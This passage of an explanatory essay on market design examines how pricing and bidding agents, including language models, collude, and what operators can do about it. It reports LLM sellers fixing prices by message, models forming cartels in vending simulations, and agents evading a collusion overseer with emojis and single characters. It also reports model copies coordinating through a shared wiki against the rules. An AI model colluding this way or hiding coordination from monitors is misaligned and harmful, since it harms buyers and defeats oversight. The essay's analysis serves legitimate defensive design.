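Four hours after rivals made a large late change to their high-priced offers, ATCO was 2.5 percentage points more likely to make a late change of its own, and Capital Power was 2.2 points more likely. These are substantial increases over their usual rates of 12.1% and 6.2%. TransCanada showed no such response. Some evidence also suggests that companies treated particular rivals differently. For instance, when TransCanada raised its offers, its new prices followed Capital Power's earlier prices more closely than those of other companies.

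In the hours when TransCanada could have seen Capital Power's one-dollar steps in the latest report, it priced its own late offers about $30 lower, which fits collusion badly. A company following a signal to keep prices high would be unlikely to do that, but one that saw a chance to undercut might. A later paper, *Pricing Patterns in Wholesale Electricity Markets* (Brown and Eckert, 2019), supports the monitor's case. It found that the companies with distinctive patterns could have made more money by changing their bids on their own, and a company acting purely for itself would be expected to take that extra profit.

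The Alberta Utilities Commission ordered an end to the report in May 2017. A majority concluded that it had strengthened companies' market power in some conditions and could be used for signalling, but that the evidence did not show coordination in any specific instance. A company can use information about its rivals to raise its own price profitably without any understanding between them, and Alberta permitted such independent price increases in principle.

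*Offer Price Information and the Exercise of Market Power*, by Olmstead, Ayres and Lomas, estimates that offer changes made after the last usable report came out raised prices by an average of 4.2% between 2010 and 2015. Two of the three worked for the monitor that brought the case. Their estimate also assumes that companies would have left their earlier offers alone without the report. Brown and colleagues object to the same assumption in similar evidence from the hearing, because a company that knew it would get no new information might have made a different offer from the start.

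Removing the names did not make the generators anonymous, and Brown and his co-authors conclude that such restrictions "may be ineffective". Alberta had to stop publishing the offers themselves. It seems to have lost little by doing so, since *Wholesale Price Prediction* (Brown, Eckert and Silveira, 2025) found that the report had improved companies' price forecasts only slightly.

### How agents give themselves away

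Software agents would leave the same kinds of traces, and they are better than people at finding them. Brown and his co-authors searched for simple patterns in price endings and block sizes, whereas an agent could test thousands of combinations overnight. If the operator released the names later, as in Alberta, an agent could also use sixty days of named bids as labelled training data for recognising who placed the anonymous bids that follow.

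An operator can remove some identifying traces by restricting what agents may submit. If Alberta had accepted only whole-dollar prices, TransCanada's endings would have disappeared, though Capital Power's one-dollar steps would not. Ten-dollar steps would have removed both, but coarse prices also make collusion easier by reducing the profit from undercutting. In the four-seller market, a seller that cheats by bidding 99 makes a profit of 39. If bids must be multiples of 10, it has to bid 90 and makes only 30. If a price war still reduces profits to zero, the weight that sellers must put on the next round for collusion to hold falls from about 0.74 to 0.67. The operator should therefore keep bid steps small compared with the seller's profit margin, but no smaller than competition requires.

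Fixed templates, such as a form with set fields for price, quantity and delivery date, leave much less room for writing style, which can reveal who is bidding. A trained classifier can often tell which language model wrote a passage, so if each seller uses a different model, a free-text product description may identify the bidder as clearly as a name. If several sellers use the same model, the style reveals less about who is bidding, but it does show those sellers that a rival may make similar decisions to theirs, which raises the separate problem of shared models.

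Timing and payments can still reveal who the bidders are. An agent that always responds within two seconds, or always bids on the hour, is easy to recognise. The operator can prevent this by holding the bids until the round closes and publishing them in random order. If agents settle their deals on a public blockchain, a seller's reused payment address links all its sales, so the operator would need to route payments through its own account.

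Pseudonyms help only if they change. A seller known permanently as "Seller 7" is as easy to punish as one with a name, and rivals can gather evidence over time about who is behind the pseudonym. Suppose seller A ends 40% of its bids in a five and each of the other three sellers does so 20% of the time. A single bid ending in a five raises the probability that it came from A from 25% to 40%, but that is too little evidence to act on. If 20 of the 50 bids under one pseudonym end in a five, the probability that A is behind them is about 98%. If sellers get a new pseudonym for every auction, rivals have only one bid per pseudonym to go on.

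That protection fails if a single bid is distinctive enough, as TransAlta's 230-megawatt-hour blocks were. If only one seller can fill an order for 10,000 units by Friday, its offer to do so identifies it. The operator could split large orders into standard lots, but this would somewhat disadvantage sellers that are cheaper when they supply the whole order.

### Identifiers that rivals cannot see

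Many proposals for governing AI agents would instead give each agent a lasting identifier tied to the person or company responsible for it, so that others could find out who that is and look up the agent's record. Buyers have good reason to want this, since without it a seller that fails to deliver could return the next day under a new name. But if rivals can see the identifier too, a ring can follow each member across every market where its agent trades and punish it there.

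The two aims are compatible if the operator knows who every bidder is but the bidders cannot identify their rivals. The FCC's 2008 auction worked this way, and so do the American government's reverse auctions while bidding is open. An agent marketplace could require every agent to prove to the operator whom it represents, then give it a new pseudonym for each auction. The operator would keep the full record, which it needs to catch one company bidding through several accounts and to ban agents that cheat.

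A detailed reputation record can identify a seller even when its name is hidden. For example, a rating of 4.87 from 1,213 completed orders probably belongs to only one seller. The operator could instead show buyers a broad band, such as "above 4.5", or confirm only that a seller meets the buyer's requirements. Cryptographic credentials let an agent prove that its rating is above a threshold without revealing the rating or its identity, so buyers don't have to rely on the operator to report the rating honestly.

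The buyer usually learns who the seller is when the goods arrive, so a ring member can place small orders to find out who fills them. If pseudonyms change with every auction, each test purchase identifies only one winning bid, but enough of them would again provide named examples to learn from. Hiding identities hardly works in a posted-price shop, because shoppers want to know whom they are buying from and any seller can browse as a customer.

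The register of identities is also valuable to the operator. If the operator sells on its own marketplace, as some large platforms do, its sales agents must not have access to the register, or they would be the only bidders who could match every pseudonym to an identity.

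## Delaying, averaging and blurring rivals' prices

In a posted-price shop, buyers need to see the prices, so the operator can't seal them as it would in an auction. It can still choose whether sellers' agents receive every rival's current price, last month's prices, an average, or a figure with added noise. In simulations, noise weakened collusion only modestly, while averages disrupted it badly when sellers changed their prices at different moments. Evidence from concrete and petrol markets suggests that a delay of a few months offers little protection against collusion, and that publishing prices sometimes helps buyers more than it harms them.

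### How programs learned to punish price cuts

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested what happens when sellers can see each other's prices. Two Q-learning programs sold similar but not identical products that cost 1 to supply. Competition would have led to a price of about 1.47, and a monopolist would have charged about 1.92. The programs chose among 15 prices covering slightly more than that range. Before each choice, a program saw what both sellers had charged in the previous round, and it could learn a different response to each of the 225 possible pairs of prices. The programs experimented at random, often at first and then less and less. A run ended when neither program had changed its preferred responses for 100,000 rounds.

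The collusion index averaged 0.85 over 1,000 runs. It was 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four. The index fell partly because the programs had much bigger tables to fill in. Three sellers reached about 0.75 when they had more time to experiment.

To check that the high profits came from collusion, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for one round, then let both programs set prices as they had learned to. If both had been charging 1.78, the other program typically responded with a cut of about 13%, to roughly 1.54, however large the original cut was. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. The forced cut reduced the long-run profit of the program that made it by 3% to 4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

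The programs could do this only because they saw past prices. Versions without that memory made profits only slightly above the competitive level. Some real marketplaces also offer the full visibility used in the experiment. Calvano and colleagues point out that Amazon's data interface lets sellers look up any product's current and past prices with a simple query.

### Adding noise

Green and Porter's theory, described earlier, predicts that a cartel can survive even when its members can't see each other's actions, if they fight occasional price wars. Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring*, tested whether Q-learning programs would learn this strategy on their own. Two programs chose how much to produce, and the market price equalled a demand figure minus their total output. In the main version, this figure was either 290 or 310, with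 equal probability. As in the theory, each program received only the previous market price, not the other's output.

Other versions had steady demand, larger demand shocks (five levels from 250 to 350), or visible rival output. The table gives the collusion index for each.

| What each program saw | Steady demand | Small shocks | Large shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sellers' past output | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
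| Past market price only | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.72 |

Hiding output lowered the index by about 3 points out of 100 when shocks were small and 12 when they were large. When demand was steady, programs that had only one price to follow colluded better, and the researchers think this is because they had a simpler problem to learn. After adjusting for that advantage, they estimate that poor monitoring lowered the index by about 9 points for small shocks, and the same calculation gives about 18 for large ones. The unadjusted figures of 3 and 12 points are more useful to an operator, because replacing detailed data with a single market figure also simplifies the learning problem.

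The programs learned price wars much like those in the theory. They raised output after a low price, whether a rival or weak demand had caused it. With a memory of only one round, they couldn't count how long a war had lasted. Instead, each program kept its increase in output small enough for the price to recover a little. Its next response was then milder, and the war faded out.

With small shocks, only about a third of the possible prices left any doubt about the rival's output, so the large shocks are the better test. Even the results with large shocks may overstate what an operator could achieve by adding noise to a price feed. The simulated shocks changed what the programs earned, whereas noise in a feed leaves each seller's own sales figures exact. A seller that suddenly loses customers would still have good reason to suspect that a rival had cut its price.

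What sellers know about demand also affects how they interpret one another's prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks*, Ye (2025) found that Q-learning programs still colluded when both could see the current level of demand as well as past prices. Moderately patient programs charged less when demand was strong, which reduced the gain from undercutting. When only one program could see demand, the other treated these lower prices as cheating, and the resulting price wars kept prices low throughout. A demand forecast shared with every seller could therefore help them avoid mistaking low prices for cheating.

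### Averages and independent repricing

In both studies by Calvano, Calzolari and their co-authors, the programs chose prices or quantities at the same time in every round. Online sellers usually change prices at different times. One may do so when its stock runs low, and another when visits to its website jump. Some choose moments when rivals are unlikely to respond. Repricer.com, a pricing-software provider, advises customers to schedule their most aggressive moves outside competitors' business hours.

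In *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026) had two Q-learning sellers reprice at random times. Whenever one seller reprices, the other does so at the same moment with probability $q$. If $q$ is 1, they always reprice together, as in the earlier studies, and if $q$ is 0, their timing is independent.

The researchers ran this model under three information conditions. In the first, a seller saw nothing about its rival. In the second, it saw the rival's average price since its own last update:

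$$\bar p=\frac{1}{t_k-t_{k-1}}\int_{t_{k-1}}^{t_k} p_{\text{rival}}(t)\,dt$$

Here $t_{k-1}$ and $t_k$ are the times of the seller's previous and current updates. The model rounded the average to the nearest of 15 permitted prices. In the third condition, the seller saw the rival's current price. In the last two conditions, the seller also took its own last price into account.

With no information, the programs colluded when they repriced together but became roughly competitive when their timing was independent. Their collusion worked like the cycles that Banchio and Skrzypacz found in auctions, which require both programs to return to the collusive price at about the same time. With independent timing, one program raises its price while the other's stays low, so the first loses customers and soon lowers its price again. To test this explanation, the researchers let a pair with only two prices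 reprice together 100,000 times and then made their timing independent. The pair failed to return to high prices together and charged low ones most of the time.

When sellers could see the current price, collusion persisted even at $q=0$. The index stayed very high, and the programs still punished price cuts. A seller that sees the current price knows what to respond to whenever its turn comes, so it hardly matters who moved last.

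With averages, by contrast, the programs colluded at high values of $q$ but hardly ever punished price cuts at low values. At $q=1$, the average is the rival's actual price, because the rival has charged only one price since the seller's last update. When the clocks are independent, the rival may have changed its price once or several times between the seller's updates.

The paper doesn't explain in detail why this prevents punishment, but an example suggests a reason. Suppose a seller sees that its rival's average price was 90. The rival may have cut its price from 100 to 80 halfway through the period, which calls for punishment, or raised it from 80 to 100, which calls for a return to high prices. It may also have charged 90 throughout. A program that has to respond to all three histories in the same way can't reliably punish the first and reward the second. With equally fast independent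 clocks, there is an even chance that the rival hasn't repriced and the average is exact. Fairly mild blurring therefore seems to have been enough.

Averages clearly disrupted punishment, but their benefit to buyers is less certain because prices may have stayed above the competitive level. At low $q$, the index with averages was barely above that of programs that priced at random. Under the model's demand formula, two sellers choosing at random from the permitted prices would still have an index of about 0.5, because most of those prices are above the competitive level. In a simplified run with only four possible prices, however, the programs settled at points with little collusion.

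Conjeaud and colleagues advise platforms to publish statistics aggregated over time instead of competitors' current prices. That is a reasonable starting point, but the evidence comes from tests with two sellers, one learning method and only ten runs for each value of $q$ in the conditions where programs saw prices. The sellers also couldn't choose when to reprice, and a program that could wait for its rival to move and then respond immediately might do better.

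The study averaged one rival's prices over time, but an operator could also average prices across sellers. If four sellers charge 100 and one cuts to 80, each of the others sees the average price of its three rivals fall to about 93. It can tell that someone cut their price, but not who or by how much. With only two sellers, the average reveals the rival's price exactly. Even with more sellers, averaging may not prevent collusion, because some real cartels in Sugaya and Wolitzky's examples preferred totals to detailed figures.

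### Three-month-old prices for Danish concrete

None of these simulations tested delay, but a Danish government policy did so unintentionally. In October 1993 the Danish Competition Council decided to publish the prices that individual ready-mixed concrete plants actually charged. The plants had public list prices but gave customers confidential discounts, which averaged between 25% and 31% in the data that followed. The Council hoped that contractors would use the published prices to shop around.

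It collected invoice prices from 18 plants in three regions. Roughly every quarter, it published each plant's list price, its average price and the average of its five lowest prices, for two grades of concrete. The figures were typically three months old. The first set, for January 1994, came out on 8 April.

Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997), in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*, found that average prices for those grades rose by 15% to 20% within a year, while general inflation was 1% to 2%. The change was clearest around Aarhus, the country's second-largest city, where four plants in the data supplied most of the market. Their prices rose by 20% to 25% between April and July 1994. Prices had varied by up to 30% around the average, but later converged to within 2% to 4% of it, and the deepest discounts disappeared.

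A shortage of capacity is an unlikely explanation, although construction was recovering at the time. Concrete output in 1994 was still lower than in 1991. In 1987, when output was more than 50% higher than in 1994, plants used only about 41% of their capacity. Cement, the main raw material, became cheaper.

The researchers had no prices from before 1994 or from regions outside the scheme, which limits what the case can prove. The regional differences do fit their explanation, since prices rose much less in Copenhagen, where the Council covered only half of the plants, and in Northern Jutland, where plants were too far apart to compete much. However, the Council sampled only the first month of each quarter, so plants could have moved some discounts to other months or to other grades, and the average price of all Danish concrete did not rise in the same way. The Council stopped publishing prices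 in December 1996 after concluding that actual prices had moved closer to list prices only by going up.

A three-month delay was too short to make the threat of punishment ineffective in such a stable market. A discount given in February could first affect the April figures, which came out in July, five months after the discount. With the yearly weight of 0.9 from the Kumatori study, $\delta^L$ would still be about 0.96, well above the 0.75 that four sellers need to sustain collusion.

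The delay probably reduced the figures' value more for buyers than for sellers. A contractor ordering concrete today needs today's price, but a plant checking whether its neighbor gave secret discounts can use an old one. An operator that delays the same feed for everyone may therefore discourage comparison shopping without doing much to stop collusion.

### Petrol-price websites in Chile and Germany

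Disclosure can also increase competition when buyers can use current prices. In 2012 the Chilean government required petrol stations to post their prices on a public website and update them within 15 minutes of any change at the pump. The website covered the region around Santiago from March and the whole country by July. *Who Benefits from Information Disclosure?* (Luco, 2018) compared stations already on the website with stations still waiting to join, in six large cities. Disclosure, however, raised margins by about 9% on average, and by similar amounts for all the major brands.

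Disclosure raised margins by about 12% in the poorest areas and lowered them by about 4% in the richest. Luco also had data from a phone app that recorded users' locations when they searched for prices. Margins rose with the number of searches near a station up to a point and then fell. This fits the paper's theory that stations quickly start using the website to monitor one another, and that prices come down only if enough buyers use it too. The search data can't prove this, because people may search more where prices are high, and some searches may have come from station managers checking their rivals.

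Germany's disclosure rule produced a better result. From September 2013, stations had to report every price change in real time to a transparency unit at the Federal Cartel Office. The unit gave the data free to apps and websites that agreed to pass it on to consumers, and within a year it listed 44 of them. Montag, Sagimuldina and Winter (2026) studied the rule's effects in *When Does Mandatory Price Disclosure Lower Prices?*. Montag explains in an article about the research that they compared price changes in Germany with those in France, which had no policy change at the time. The rule lowered petrol prices by four to six cents a litre and diesel prices by two to four. Those effects are large because margins in the business are only about ten cents.

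The fall was smaller for diesel even though diesel drivers used the apps more. They drive about twice as far on average, so they had probably paid closer attention to prices already and had less to learn. The Cartel Office had found that fuel stations were very well informed about one another's prices before the rule, which limited the danger that publication would help them collude. Prices fell further where local radio stations read them out and where a fuel station had several nearby competitors.

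*Increased Market Transparency in Germany's Gasoline Market* (Frondel, Horvath and colleagues, 2020), a study of more than 5,000 stations, also found that the German rule benefited buyers. Before the rule, stations had passed on rises in refinery prices more strongly than falls, and afterwards they did the reverse. But transparency did not prevent the rise in margins that Assad and colleagues linked to pricing software, mentioned in the first section, which happened in the same market while the real-time data was available.

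### When all stations reprice together

Western Australia's FuelWatch scheme publishes petrol prices and, since 2001, has required stations to change them at the same time, once a day. Stations in Perth must also tell the authorities what they will charge the following day. The scheme was intended to make the market easier for buyers to follow. Australia's competition authority and academic economists argued for years over its effect, but according to Conjeaud and colleagues, most academic work now points to higher prices and tacit collusion.

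Luco cites work by Byrne and de Roos, who found that petrol stations in Perth took twelve years to learn to coordinate as an effective cartel. The abstract of their 2019 study, which appears in a catalogue entry for *Effectiveness of Merger Remedies*, describes a gradual three-year transition. The dominant companies led price changes and tried out new prices until the others had an obvious pattern to follow, and margins rose. Learning software might need less time because it can practise in simulations first.

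Conjeaud and his co-authors see FuelWatch as a real example of the risk in their model, where simultaneous repricing made collusion easier. But FuelWatch both synchronised price changes and published prices, so the two effects can't be separated. A recent change in Germany comes closer to isolating the effect of timing. Since 1 April 2026, German petrol stations may raise prices only once a day, at noon, but may cut them at any time. Apps received real-time prices both before and after the change.

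Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?*, analyzed about 15,000 stations in the two weeks before and after the change. Petrol margins rose by five to six cents a litre, with no clear effect on diesel. Prices peaked seven or eight times a day before the rule and once a day afterwards. The single peak made it easier for drivers to find the cheapest hours, now in the late morning, but did not lower the average price.

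The noon rule may help stations coordinate, because a station that raises its price knows that its rivals can do so at the same moment. It could also raise prices without coordination, because a station that can't increase its price again until the next day may start with a higher price and cut it later if it has to. The evidence is preliminary. It covers four weeks during an oil crisis, and because the rule applied to every station in the country, the researchers had no unaffected stations for comparison. In September ntv's *Wird die 12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen wieder abgeschafft?* (2026) reported that the hoped-for lower prices had not arrived and that the rule's future was on the agenda of the Bundesrat, the upper house of the German parliament.

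### Why the results differ

The table compares the five cases.

| Case | What sellers could newly see | Use by buyers | Repricing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish concrete, 1994 | Rivals' secret discounts, about three months late | Little sign of any | Separate deals | Prices up 15–20% |
| Chilean petrol, 2012 | Pump prices, within 15 minutes | High in some areas, low in others | At each station's choice | Margins up 9% on average |
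| German fuel, 2013 | Little that was new | Dozens of apps and websites | At each station's choice | Petrol down 4–6 cents a litre, diesel 2–4 |
| Perth petrol, from 2001 | Rivals' daily prices | Some | All together, once a day | Higher margins after some years |
| German fuel, 2026 | Nothing new | Apps as before | Increases only at noon | Petrol margins up 5–6 cents a litre |

The effect of publication depends on what sellers already know, because it can't improve monitoring that is already good. The Danish plants learned about their rivals' secret discounts, while the German stations learned little. An operator can therefore start by asking what sellers would learn from a new feed that they can't already find out. That may be a great deal on a marketplace where agents negotiate each sale in private, but a feed adds much less where every price is on a public page.

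Sellers gain more by undercutting rivals when more buyers use the data to compare prices, because a small cut then attracts many of them. If few buyers compare prices, a cut wins little extra business, and the main users of the data are rival sellers. AI shopping agents could make comparison much more common, which would strengthen the case for publishing current prices.

But a cartel can survive even when buyers are informed. Erdemli (2025) estimated a model of a retail fuel market where the leading brands had coordinated both before and after a transparency policy. Margins fell as more buyers became informed, but the leading brands coordinated just as much. Publication may also have no visible effect. Bernhardt, Breiderhoff and Dewenter (2025), in *New Evidence on Price Effects of Transparency Regulations in European Fuel Markets*, found no notable change in prices from French transparency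 rules.

Timing has the weakest field evidence, since Perth combined it with publication and the German data from 2026 covers only a few weeks. But both cases are consistent with the simulations, and an operator can easily avoid creating the problem, since it has little reason to make all sellers change their prices at noon. If it processes price changes in batches, it could instead apply each one after a short random delay. Random timing is unlikely to be enough where sellers can see current prices, because the simulated programs colluded under those conditions even with independent clocks.

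### Agents that collect prices themselves

A delayed or averaged feed limits only agents that depend on it. If buyers can see current prices, a seller's agent can record them from the same pages and respond. That would move the seller from the simulation's average-price condition to its current-price condition, where collusion survived. An agent that reprices as soon as it notices a rival's change also brings the two sellers' price changes closer together in time. Conjeaud and his co-authors make this point when they note that $q$ can stand for how well a seller's software tracks a rival's website in real time. They suggest regulating how sellers collect, or "scrape", prices so that buyers can still see them.

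Enforcing such a rule is difficult because collecting prices takes few queries. A seller that checks three rivals every hour makes only 72 queries a day. A daily limit of 20 queries per account would stop a single account from doing this, but not four accounts sharing the work. More frequent checks are easier to spot. Checking three rivals every five minutes takes 864 queries a day, which is a lot for a human shopper but might be normal for an AI shopping agent that serves many customers.

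The operator could show prices only to verified buyers, or require a deposit before an agent can request many quotes. A seller could still pose as a buyer by using an employee's account, or buy the data from a price-comparison service. The German transparency unit requires apps to pass its data on to consumers, but a station manager can open the same apps. Buyers and rivals are hard to tell apart even afterwards. The Chilean search records include where each search took place, but not whether a driver or a rival made it.

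An operator has more control over information that never appears on a public page. A seller's agent can see that a rival charges 80, but not how many orders it filled at that price or what private discounts it gave. If prices are negotiated, an agent posing as a buyer can get a quote but doesn't learn what other customers paid. Delaying and averaging are therefore more likely to work for sales volumes and completed deals than for posted prices. The Danish case suggests that sellers also find data on completed deals the hardest to collect on their own.

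Cutting off only some sellers from rivals' prices can weaken competition. *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (Byrne, de Roos and colleagues, 2023) studies a petrol market in which companies shared detailed, frequently updated prices until an antitrust settlement cut off one of them. Price competition then weakened and margins rose. The researchers' explanation is that a company that can't follow its rivals closely is in effect committed to its price, so its rivals can raise their own prices with less fear that it will quickly undercut them.

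The same imbalance could arise on a marketplace that delays its official feed while the best-equipped agents keep scraping current prices. Unequal access does not always help sellers, since unequal information about demand led to lower prices in Ye's simulation. But an operator planning to delay its feed should first check whether some sellers can get around the delay. The petrol market shows that cutting off one seller can make matters worse, though it doesn't show what would have happened if every company had lost the data.

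## Coordination through messages and shared models

The rules described so far limit what agents learn about their rivals' bids and prices. They don't prevent two sellers' agents from agreeing on a price in a chat, or from choosing the same high price because both run the same language model. An operator has considerable control over chat between agents, but much less over which models its sellers use.

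### Sellers that could talk

Even patient sellers need some way to arrive at a high price together, and talking is the obvious one.

Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, tested how much messaging helps sellers collude. Five sellers and five buyers, all language models, traded metal in lots for 30 rounds. Each lot cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer, so the researchers took $90 as the competitive price. In every round, the system matched the highest bids with the lowest asking prices, and each pair traded at the midpoint if the bid was at least as high as the asking price. In ten sessions, each seller could send one message per round to all the others, and in another ten they could not. The instructions never suggested using the messages to collude.

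With messages, the sellers' asking prices stayed above $90 on average and became more similar. Without them, asking prices were no longer above the competitive level after the first ten rounds. The effect on trade prices was smaller. They averaged $90.52 with messages and $87.71 without, and the margins of error overlap. Sellers who could exchange messages earned less in total, about $451 per session against $613, though this difference could also be due to chance. Buyers could refuse to pay, and judging from the averages, there were roughly 43 trades per session with messages and 80 without. Each missed trade lost a possible gain of $20, so a cartel can harm a market even when it doesn't raise its members' profits.

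*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* describes a test of 13 models, most from the first half of 2025. Three buyers and three sellers traded for eight rounds with sealed bids, seeing only past trades. They could also message anyone. The agents had instructions to maximise profit but no hint about what the messages were for. With every model, agents used the messages to fix prices, and some organised bid rotations.

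Another language model, OpenAI's o3, read the records and scored each game for illegality out of ten. The share of games scoring seven or more ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4. The scores are based on what the agents wrote and do not measure what buyers paid, and the test had no comparison group of sellers that did not exchange messages. It shows that sealed bids give little protection when bidders can tell one another their bids.

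Anthropic found that newer models were also ready to collude. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three to eight agents with identical costs sold the same goods, each trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents were given a private channel, one pointed out in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

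Anthropic then removed every direct channel between the agents, but they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but does not report the prices. They matter because sellers of identical goods would also match to the penny if competition had driven them all down to cost.

### Cartels between vending machines

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, has seen price-fixing in several generations of models. In its Vending-Bench simulation, a model runs a vending machine business for a year. In the Arena version, several models run competing machines at the same location and can email one another. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 competed against Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and an older Claude model. Inc. reports that Opus 4.6 organised a price cartel among them.

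Later models differed in how readily they did this. Opus 4.8 still took part in price cartels, but less than its predecessors, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The next model, Claude Fable 5, reversed the trend. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, it was the only one of three competitors to propose price-fixing in the Arena, and it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. An operator therefore can't assume that the problem will disappear as models improve, or that test results for one version will hold for the next.

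Agents do not always keep their agreements. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a run from the summer of 2026 in which GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 competed on a simulated San Francisco street and emailed under pseudonyms. All three paid $1.50 for a drink. Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15, and once the others had agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026). The cut reduced Sol's margin from 65 cents to 64 cents per drink and gave it a chance to take its rivals' customers.

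Messages help sellers reach an agreement but don't make them keep it. Members can still cheat by undercutting, as Stigler expected, so a cartel whose members communicate still has to catch those that do. Hiding completed sales and private discounts therefore remains useful even if an operator can't stop every conversation.

### Blocking and limiting messages

In most marketplaces, competing sellers have no business reason to talk to each other, so blocking messages between them disrupts little legitimate business and makes explicit collusion harder. The exceptions are sellers that subcontract to one another or bid jointly for an order too big for either. The operator could handle those requests separately and keep a record of their messages.

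Reading the messages is a weaker alternative. Agrawal and colleagues added an overseer, another language model that read all the sellers' messages and scored them for collusion. If it gave the highest score, the system limited every seller to five characters per message for the rest of the session. The average trade price fell from $90.52 to $86.24, below the $87.71 average in sessions without messages. But some sellers kept trying to coordinate with emojis or single characters, such as a down arrow.

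The overseer made almost no difference when the sellers were also under pressure from their own company. In those sessions, the chief executive threatened in a note to decommission agents that failed to keep healthy margins. Trade prices averaged $96.26 without the overseer and $96.16 with it. These prices may not be entirely due to collusion, because the chief executive also told each agent that management was tracking its average selling price. A seller could raise that average on its own by refusing low-priced trades. A marketplace operator can't see or rule out such instructions.

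Blocking messages between sellers also leaves them free to message buyers. In some of the games in *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, agents could message only the other side of the market, and sellers made arrangements with individual buyers. In one game, a seller running Claude Opus 4 agreed to ask 40 if the buyer bid 64, so that they would trade at the midpoint of 52. The low ask and high bid put them both at the front of the queue, ahead of rivals bidding honestly.

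This trick depends on the midpoint rule. A buyer that had to pay its own bid of 64 would not have offered so much. The trick is also less clearly harmful than a sellers' cartel, since a buyer and a seller agreeing on a price is ordinary trade, but it defeats the purpose of a sealed auction. An auction with a good payment rule does not need private messages between buyers and sellers while bidding is open. The operator can send buyers' questions and the answers to every bidder.

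### What fixed fields lose

One-to-one negotiation requires messages, but the operator can replace free text with a form. An offer might contain a price, a quantity and a delivery date, and the reply might be yes, no or a counter-offer in the same fields. Agents would then have no obvious place to propose fixing a price, as in "let's all hold at 98".

It also prevents much of what makes negotiation worthwhile. Suppose a buyer wants 100 chairs by Friday. A seller has 60 in stock and can deliver the other 40 on Monday at a discount. Both might prefer this to no deal, but a form with one quantity and one date can't express it. The operator could add fields for split deliveries, substitutes, bundles and damaged packaging, but would have to anticipate each one. Forms suit standard goods such as electricity or advertising space. They would have worked poorly for Anthropic's Project Deal, which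 involved second-hand belongings that each needed their own description.

Fixed fields don't remove every signal either. In the four-seller market, a form that accepts whole-number prices from 60 to 100, quantities up to 100 and any date in the next 30 days allows 123,000 different offers. That is more than enough to hide a code, as bidders in American spectrum auctions did in the final digits of their bids. A seller who signals this way can lose money, though, because somebody may accept the offer. Operators can make signalling more expensive by making every offer binding and hiding rejected offers from rivals.

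A mixed design may be the best compromise. Sellers first submit sealed offers on a form, and the buyer then negotiates in free text with the one or two it likes best. The sellers never write to each other, and competition sets a starting price before any negotiation begins. The free-text stage still needs some monitoring, because a seller could pose as a buyer to reach a rival, and ordinary-looking messages can carry a meaning that only another agent would recognise.

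### High prices without a message

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put two GPT-4 agents in the market that Calvano and colleagues had built for Q-learning. The agents set prices for 300 rounds and could not communicate. Each had its own notes and a record of the last 100 rounds, as in the researchers' auction experiment, and here the record included both sellers' prices. Nobody told the agents how demand worked or that their rivals were computers.

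The researchers compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. Both told the agent to make maximising long-run profit its top priority and to explore many strategies. One also warned it against actions that undermine profitability. The other encouraged risky experiments and reminded it that charging less than a competitor usually leads to more sales.

Prices ended up above the competitive level with either version. With the warning about profitability, they were substantially higher, and the two sellers together made nearly as much as a monopolist would. Agents without the reminder still gave the right answer when the researchers asked whether a lower price sells more, so the difference in prices came from a change of emphasis rather than new information.

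The agents' notes suggest why, since those given the warning about profitability wrote more often about avoiding price wars. To test whether this concern affected prices, the researchers reset the runs to an early round, replaced an agent's notes with one sentence about the danger of a price war, and let it choose again. The agent then set a substantially higher price. The agents also tended to respond to a rival's price cut by cutting their own prices, and these cuts faded over several rounds, much as the Q-learners' had.

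An operator can't do much with the finding about wording, because sellers write their own instructions and have no reason to show them to the marketplace. An explicit ban may not help either. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) describes a study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which telling the agents not to collude did not reduce collusion, but outside enforcement did.

Every agent in the experiment by Fish and co-authors saw its rival's prices, so the results don't show whether hiding those prices would have prevented the collusion. For sellers that share a model, there are theoretical reasons to doubt that it would.

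### Copies of one model

Two people who can't communicate may still meet if each goes to the most obvious place. Copies of a language model are unusually good at this kind of coordination because the same choices are obvious to all of them. When Anthropic had 30 agents start work on a game at the same time, 18 of them gave their separate versions of the code the same name.

Copies can exploit this even without knowing about each other. In *More than Independent*, a study from November 2026, copies of a model passed one another quiz answers through a shared wiki by guessing the same page titles. Nobody had told them that the other players were copies, and the rules forbade sharing. Across the five models in the study, the collusion rate rose from 17% with two copies to 56% with 128. Sellers might coordinate in a similar way by choosing an obvious price.

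Cao and Hu (2026), in *LLM Collusion*, turn this idea into a market model in which two sellers ask the same language model whether to charge a high or a low price, and always follow its advice. In their example, each seller earns 3 if both charge the high price and 2 if both charge the low one. If their prices differ, the seller with the low price earns 3.5 and the other earns 1.5. Each seller would therefore earn more by charging the low price, whatever the other does.

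In each round, the language model has a hidden leaning, towards high prices with probability $\theta$ and towards low prices otherwise. The advice each seller receives matches that leaning with probability $\rho$, which Cao and Hu call output fidelity. A seller raises $\rho$ by setting the model to give consistent answers.

From time to time, the provider retrains the model on both sellers' results. $\theta$ rises if high-price advice has earned more on average than low-price advice, and falls if it has earned less.

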